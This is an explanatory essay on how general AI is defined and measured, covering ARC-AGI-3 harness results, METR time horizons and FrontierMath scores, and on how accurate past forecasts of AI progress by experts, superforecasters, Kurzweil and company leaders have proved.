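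The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a fairly direct comparison of the two routes. In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the contest's six problems. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems then solved four, some only after days of computing. In 2025, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of that year's six problems, working from the ordinary text and within the contest's time limit.

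Dreyfus and Mitchell seem to have been right about Deep Blue and Watson, which contributed almost nothing to later general models. GPT-3 fits their argument much less well, because later models were developed directly from it. In their defense, GPT-3 seems never to have been narrow in the relevant sense, since its training data were so broad. But that also means their objection was less relevant to the systems that led to general models.

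The integration view also has some merit. Companies now train their models separately on coding, mathematics, computer use and much else, so the result may be one general ability or a large collection of narrow ones inside a single network. The best way to find out is to test the models on tasks they weren't trained to do.

### Where did joining parts help?

The clearest case of narrow systems being joined successfully involves images. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Haotian Liu and colleagues connected an existing image network to an existing language model with a small extra layer and some further training. The combined system could answer questions about photographs, which neither part could do alone, so it is an example of the convergence that the roadmaps describe, though on a much smaller scale.

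Some developers of speech systems have since replaced joined components with a single model. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* describes Dessa, a model that the payments company Block trained only on recorded conversations, without any text. Block says the model listens and talks at the same time and detects sarcasm and frustration. The start-up Rime took the opposite approach with its product Prism, which keeps a separate text step. Prism drafts each reply as text, which gives a call centre more control because it can check the reply before the customer hears anything.

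Much of what engineers now connect to a model is ordinary software, such as a web browser, a place to run code, or a store of notes. Sometimes the model writes the software itself. When ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a place to run code while it played unfamiliar puzzle games, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. Here the general model came first and wrote narrow programs as it needed them, which is roughly the reverse of the order in the roadmaps.

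### The six fields in late 2026

Scott and colleagues expected the Internet of Things to mature first, then computer vision, then robotics and language, and finally reasoning. The best way to check this order is to compare their descriptions of each field with what machines could do by late 2026.

The Internet of Things is well behind the expectations of the time, with less than half the forecast number of connected devices in 2020. Scott and colleagues required smart cities and settled privacy worries, and these don't look close either.

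Computer vision has improved a lot, mostly inside models that also handle language. Scott and colleagues partly expected this, writing that human-level vision would need some reasoning. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software. It is harder to say whether machine vision is now as hard to fool as human vision, which was the other part of Scott and colleagues' standard.

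Language ability arrived long before the forecast date of around 2050. Its low starting score was based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a contest that asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone can't settle it. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, the best score rose from 58% in 2016 to over 90% by 2019. Within a few more years, chatbots could hold complex conversations on almost any topic, which was the main requirement for a language score of 10.

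Robotics is the field where a slow forecast still looks reasonable. In 2016 the winner of Amazon's shelf-stocking contest made errors about 16% of the time. Ten years later, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and both systems are far from a robot that can do a wide range of jobs without training for them.

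Machine learning is the hardest of the six to judge. Scott and colleagues expected programs to need much less data as they improved, but models now train on far more data than in 2017. Once trained, though, they can learn some new tasks from very little experience, as the puzzle games show.

The biggest surprise was reasoning, which the model projected would reach only half its full score by 2040. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best AI model scored about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected the problems in between, after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier score, but they can't explain a score as low as 5%. The more important caveat is that these problems have definite answers that a program can check, which makes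 them similar to the problems used in reinforcement learning and quite unlike deciding which problem is worth working on.

The forecast order was therefore nearly the reverse of the actual order, at least for the fields at each end. Language, vision and reasoning also improved together, because they were increasingly abilities of the same models. It therefore makes little sense to forecast a separate growth rate for each and expect somebody to integrate them later.

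### Can the models handle unfamiliar problems?

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of generality than mathematics because the player gets no instructions. In each of its simple turn-based games, the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and used the median number of moves among those who completed each level as the human baseline.

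ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives separate scores for two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
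|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the better harness and reasoning switched off than it ever did with the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with a little reasoning than with none, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. Perhaps a model that reasons in private writes less in its notes and then loses the reasoning.

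OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

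Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The Standard harness is better for comparing models. The best score on it rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in early July to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 later that month and 62.7% for Astra in early September. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which greatly exaggerates the progress. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for finding out what a machine can do, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and nobody would test them by making them forget it. ARC Prize still believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

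With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games.

ARC Prize's *Results* has since listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all tested in November 2026. These scores shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because the list doesn't include the harness used, and its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result. On the same list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC Prize's first test and 81.7% on its second, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The earlier tests are puzzles that don't respond to the player, so a model can evidently be very good at them without being able to explore, though the harness may partly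 explain the low ARC-AGI-3 score.

Sarma and colleagues warn that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, did so in about six months.

### Long tasks and reliability

METR's time horizon measures how much work a model can do without help. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The result was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

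METR gives several reasons to treat the exact values with caution. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the test has too few tasks that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR changed its set of tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A later correction to the curve-fitting lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that such modelling choices matter more as the test runs out of hard tasks. Still, these changes are small compared with a rise of more than 270-fold.

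A success rate of 50% is also much too low for most jobs. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and a fifth of that at 80%. If success follows the type of curve METR uses, the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

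The last row extends the curve further than the evidence would justify for any real model. But it shows how someone who reads about 16-hour tasks and someone who has to check every page of a model's work could be describing the same system.

OpenAI's other figures for Astra are just as uneven. Alongside 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the AGI Society lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An excellent score on one test is therefore a poor guide to the others. These scores don't prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work, because they also depend on how hard each test is.

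### How can anyone measure generality?

Morris and colleagues proposed their grid in 2023 and placed that year's chatbots at "emerging", the lowest level of general AI. They judged that no system had reached the next level, "competent", which requires performing as well as a median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They left others to develop the tests for placing systems on the grid.

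*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, based on a psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

The equal weights are convenient but hard to justify. A model with perfect scores in nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90%, which sounds nearly general, but a brilliant new employee who forgot everything each night would be useless in many jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the weakest ability limits the whole system. They also warn that developers can hide a weakness with a workaround, such as giving the model a very long text to read in place of a memory. The Provider Adapter's compressed histories are arguably such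 a workaround, although they clearly work well within a single game.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also starts from a list of cognitive abilities. ARC Prize instead defines general AI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. A machine that can already do thousands of jobs but can't learn another would do well on a list of abilities but badly on ARC Prize's definition.

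Current models fall short most clearly at learning after deployment. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks general AI could arrive by 2028 or 2029, but he says researchers still have to solve problems including continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). Astra can work out the rules of a game faster than most people, but its underlying network doesn't change as it plays. Unless somebody saves its notes or trains it further, it has to work out the rules again next time.

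### Has general AI arrived?

Huang and Brockman think so, though Brockman was giving his personal view. Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI made no official declaration. He calls Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence doesn't yet cover the full range of real life or show that Astra can do most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's charter defines general AI by such work, and the company has its own test of professional work, GDPval. A GDPval result for Astra could have helped to settle the second point, but OpenAI published none, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

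ARC Prize had the best excuse to announce general AI, since Astra had just mastered its test, but its write-up states, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt does say on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of general AI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, while the real world is open-ended. This position is reasonable, but it makes it hard to test whether a system is general AI, since one could say the same of any benchmark that a machine has just mastered.

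Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the field, set his standard in advance. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these tasks when he replied to Huang. The AGI Society lists them beside older proposals, including the Turing test and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It concludes that no test is generally accepted and that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities.

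The AGI Society also raises a problem about what counts as one system. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would treat the abilities of two systems as if they belonged to one. This distinction wouldn't matter under the survey definitions that let machines succeed collectively.

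In November the debate turned to superintelligence. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived, but he didn't say which model he meant or offer any evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Even if experts confirm the proof, it would show extraordinary ability in mathematics, in partnership with a mathematician. That would not by itself show superintelligence, which is supposed to cover nearly every domain.

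Yann LeCun answered that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports one reader's reply that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. The 20 hours do leave out most of what a young driver has learned, but that earlier learning wasn't about driving, and the ability to reuse it in a car is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. Astra can do something similar in a puzzle game, but nobody has yet built a robot that can do it in an ordinary house.

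## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Most forecasts of general AI cannot be scored yet because their dates have not arrived. The dates in the earliest forecasts have passed, and they were much too early.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". That is about as demanding as the definition in the AI Impacts surveys. Simon had already predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly 40. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of such predictions, also includes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person would more likely than not be built by 2000. That qualification makes his error less embarrassing than Simon's. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky,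 another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he had been misquoted.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast general AI by around 2010. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by then. The fastest machines of 2010 were over a hundred times faster than his estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to build a general AI with them.

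Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012) covers a database of 257 such predictions. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years ahead. This is suspicious because the predictions went back to the 1950s, and the expected wait should have got shorter over time. Perhaps many people pick a date close enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to hold them to it. But people who think general AI is a century away may also rarely announce it, which would produce a similar pattern. The AI Impacts dates of 2047 and 2042 fall in the same range, since they were 24 and 18 years ahead when researchers gave them, and so does the 2026 expert panel's date of 2050.

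Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were just like everyone else's. Katja Grace later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. Experts sometimes expect slower progress than the public and sometimes faster. *Timeline of AI timelines* describes a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which AI experts gave 2109 as the year by which machines would be 90% likely to match people at human professions, while readers of a news website gave 2060. But on the 2026 panel, members of the public expected slower progress than the experts did.

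Surveys have been wrong less often than individuals, but only because the dates they predicted have not arrived. Zhang and colleagues, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 surveys on the date of human-level AI, going back to 1972, and every pooled date was after 2030. A few of the probabilities surveys gave for earlier years can now be checked. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, for example, gave a 10% chance of general AI by 2022, but its absence that year is about as consistent with a 10% chance as with no chance.

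### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true?

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions to be scored for accuracy, but the score depends on who calculates it. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, which gives the 86% in Metatrends' title.

Armstrong divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. They rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. He repeated the exercise with about a hundred of the book's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them false.

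Much of the difference comes from vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". A scorer might count that as correct because such products were on sale, or as wrong because few people wore them. Kurzweil also counted some predictions as essentially correct if they came true slightly late. Scores also depend on what counts as one prediction. If a paragraph makes one bold claim that fails and five safe ones that come true, it can be scored as a single miss or as five successes out of six.

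Even the volunteers' score for 2009 is respectable, since the predictions were made ten years ahead and many were quite specific. But most concerned gadgets and software, and a good record on portable computers is weak evidence about human-level AI in 2029. The drop in accuracy between 2009 and 2019 is another reason to be cautious about his predictions for 2045.

### Superforecasters and the maths olympiad

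More recent forecasts have usually included probabilities and clear rules for scoring, and they have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts predicted events up to 2100 and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

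Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
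| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' low probabilities for the four events are better counted as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones, since the same improvements in language models caused all four. Multiplying the probabilities gives a one-in-32,000 chance that all four would happen, but this assumes the events were independent.

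Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Forecasters also sometimes expected too much of technology. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the superforecasters expected machines to capture about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The typical forecaster beat neither rule. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the combined forecast didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This is somewhat disappointing for a tournament full of proven forecasters, although many of its questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where simple rules do well.

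### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel began in 2025, when AI was already clearly progressing quickly, and still underestimated the pace. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

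A reader's comment below that article makes the jump look less dramatic. The set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number that at least one AI could solve from three to five. The experts were still wrong, but 15 problems are too few to measure precisely how wrong.

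The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. That was over half of a year's expected progress in under three weeks, though the speed partly reflects when METR added a new model.

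The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The experts may have expected the trend to slow sharply, or they may have answered the long-range question from a general sense that eight hours was a long time. The superforecasters were less conservative on this question, giving 2028.

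A very different group, readers of the AI progress website AI Digest, did much better on most of the questions it answered about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 421 respondents' median answers with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
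| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. So whether forecasters underestimate AI depends on who they are. The AI Digest's readers predicted most of the test scores closely because they already expected rapid progress, and they overestimated one score.

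### A theorem for the 2050s

The largest error may turn out to be about mathematics. In December 2024, the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, according to Todd. An example would be one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Less than two years later, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

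Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd expects this could take several years. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, also reports troubling questions about how the company obtained it. But whether the survey's date was wrong doesn't depend on this proof alone. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 version of the task as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", with a Millennium problem only as an example. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems, according to Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The survey's date will prove decades too late only if at least one such claim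 survives checking, which seems likely but is not yet certain.

The forecast looks odd even without hindsight. In 2023 researchers expected machines to solve such a problem in about 2050, 27 years away. A year later they had moved that date to about 2054, while moving their date for machines that can do every task from 2047 to 2042. They seem to have expected machines to do everything people do for a living about 12 years before solving a problem of this kind. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since nobody's job includes reliably solving Millennium problems, but few people would have defended that order if they had seen both answers together.

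The institute's own panel was less pessimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough in mathematics. Todd recounts that Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

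Forecasts for individual tasks can change a lot in a few years. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, and those surveyed in 2019 expected it by 2034, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. The study also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey a second time when they expected general AI, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was so small that this could be chance. Still, the two results suggest that a forecast for one task is a poor guide to how the forecast for general AI will change.

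### Who came closest?

In his October 2026 comparison, Todd found that superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated recent progress. The public did about as badly as the superforecasters. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd also reviews his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the main FrontierMath set, which is easier than Tier 4, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given a 7% chance of AI solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. By his own count, three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred.

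He says one of his errors was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, when at that stage it can be as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. On a hypothetical test where the score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 64% after two and a half years. Someone who saw the first six months and expected two more points every half-year would forecast 12%.

The comparison is open to bias because Todd chose the questions, graded his own answers and had argued in March 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an unsigned website that tracks "the loudest public predictions". By September it had settled five and counted four as misses, all for predicting too much too soon. The fifth was about the mathematics gold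 medal that superforecasters had thought so unlikely.

Both impressions can be right, because the forecasters who make headlines are not a random sample. Surveys and tournaments also include people who expect little to happen, and their forecasts rarely attract attention.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Marcus points out in *Promises are cheap* that the number of radiologists has kept growing. He also recalls that in 2019 Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis in 2020, a date Musk eventually moved to 2026.

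Musk's dates for general AI have moved in both directions. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, he gave 2029 as the date in 2022, and in late 2023 he said AI would surpass the smartest human in about three years. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) treats this as the old forecast with a later date. The targets differ slightly, but the changing dates give little reason for confidence in his forecasts.

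Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. A month later the company's security chief, Jason Clinton, said that AI employees with their own memories and company logins would appear in businesses within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) judges that both forecasts failed. Both missed their dates, but coding systems improved so quickly afterwards that Amodei's error seems to have been mainly about timing.

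Todd's rule of adding up to a year works reasonably well for claims like Amodei's, but it would not have helped with forecasts about radiologists and robotaxis. Amodei's forecast depended mostly on software that his own company was building. A hospital can't replace a radiologist as soon as a program reads scans well, because the job includes other work and someone must be responsible for the diagnosis. A robotaxi company has to build cars, satisfy regulators and handle strange situations on real roads. Forecasts of general AI that include physical work or require wide use are more like those two cases than like forecasts of test scores.

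### Is *AI 2027* on schedule?

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusual because its authors have compared it with events as they happened. Todd cites their estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive after about 27 to 34 months. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

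The authors graded their own predictions and had to choose which parts of a long scenario to measure. The scenario described the single course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so progress slightly behind the scenario was roughly what they expected. By November they thought Anthropic had moved ahead of the scenario.

So far, events have tested only the ordinary part of the scenario, in which models improve, companies grow and programmers use AI more. Its distinctive claim, that AI will then take over AI research and progress will speed up enormously, is still untested. Someone who did not believe that claim could have predicted everything up to late 2026 correctly by extending trends.

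### Why were forecasts about jobs better?

Forecasts of economic change have done better than forecasts of test scores. Todd and most of the forecasters he compares expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (Wolfe, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman describing the industry's record as "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". The economist David Autor suggests in the same article that company leaders may have noticed either that the labour market isn't changing as fast as they expected or that predicting economic ruin is bad for business.

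The forecasters deserve only modest credit for this. GDP and employment change slowly, so "about the same as last year" is nearly always a good short-range forecast, as the tournament's no-change rule showed, and it would have looked good right up until a sudden change.

Company revenue is the big exception. The AI Digest's readers expected about half the actual figure for 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The panel's typical forecast was that people would do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. AI was therefore spreading faster than forecasters expected, though it had not yet had a large effect on the economy as a whole. The revenue figures fit poorly with the view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI,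 that models get more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the sceptics do.

### From a test score to 2050

The clearest limit on all this evidence is that people were forecasting events much closer than the end of 2050, which is almost 9,000 days away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

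Recent forecasting errors vary too much to give a single correction for long-range dates. Todd expected near-perfect FrontierMath scores in a little over five years, and they took about one. If the panel's 24-year wait for general AI shrank by the same factor, general AI would arrive around 2031. But the same forecasters' expectations about GDP would need no correction, and the promised dates for robotaxis would need to be moved later. The right correction for general AI depends on whether it is more like a difficult test or more like a change in the economy, and much of the disagreement among forecasters is about that question.

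For this reason, people can agree about every test score and still give dates decades apart. Epoch AI cites the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that general AI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how well the tests measure the ability to do real work. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected AI to master every task by 2030 were about as accurate for 2025 as people who expected it later. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. Neither result helps much in identifying whose long-range forecast is right.

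Waiting a few years does little to show which forecaster to trust, unless general AI arrives in that time. As a made-up example, suppose one forecaster gives a 25% chance of general AI by 2030, another gives 8%, and a reader initially trusts them equally. If 2030 passes without general AI, the reader's trust in the second forecaster should rise only from 50% to 55%. If general AI arrives by then, trust in the first should rise to about 76%.

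People must also agree on whether general AI has arrived, which, unlike a test score, requires a judge. The tournament made the philosopher Nick Bostrom its only judge. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, and experts gave 9%. The expert panel's majority vote is less arbitrary, but questions about what a panel will think can cause confusion. In a separate question, panelists forecast what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI's progress in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the institute for reporting these shares as probabilities. Panelists would answer 30% whether they were nearly certain that 30% of their colleagues would choose the slow scenario or thought this only slightly more likely than not.

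Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events that forecasters call 50% likely happen half the time. The tournament's next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030, and should give the first good evidence on whether people who forecast AI well five to eight years ahead differ from other forecasters in their longer-term views.
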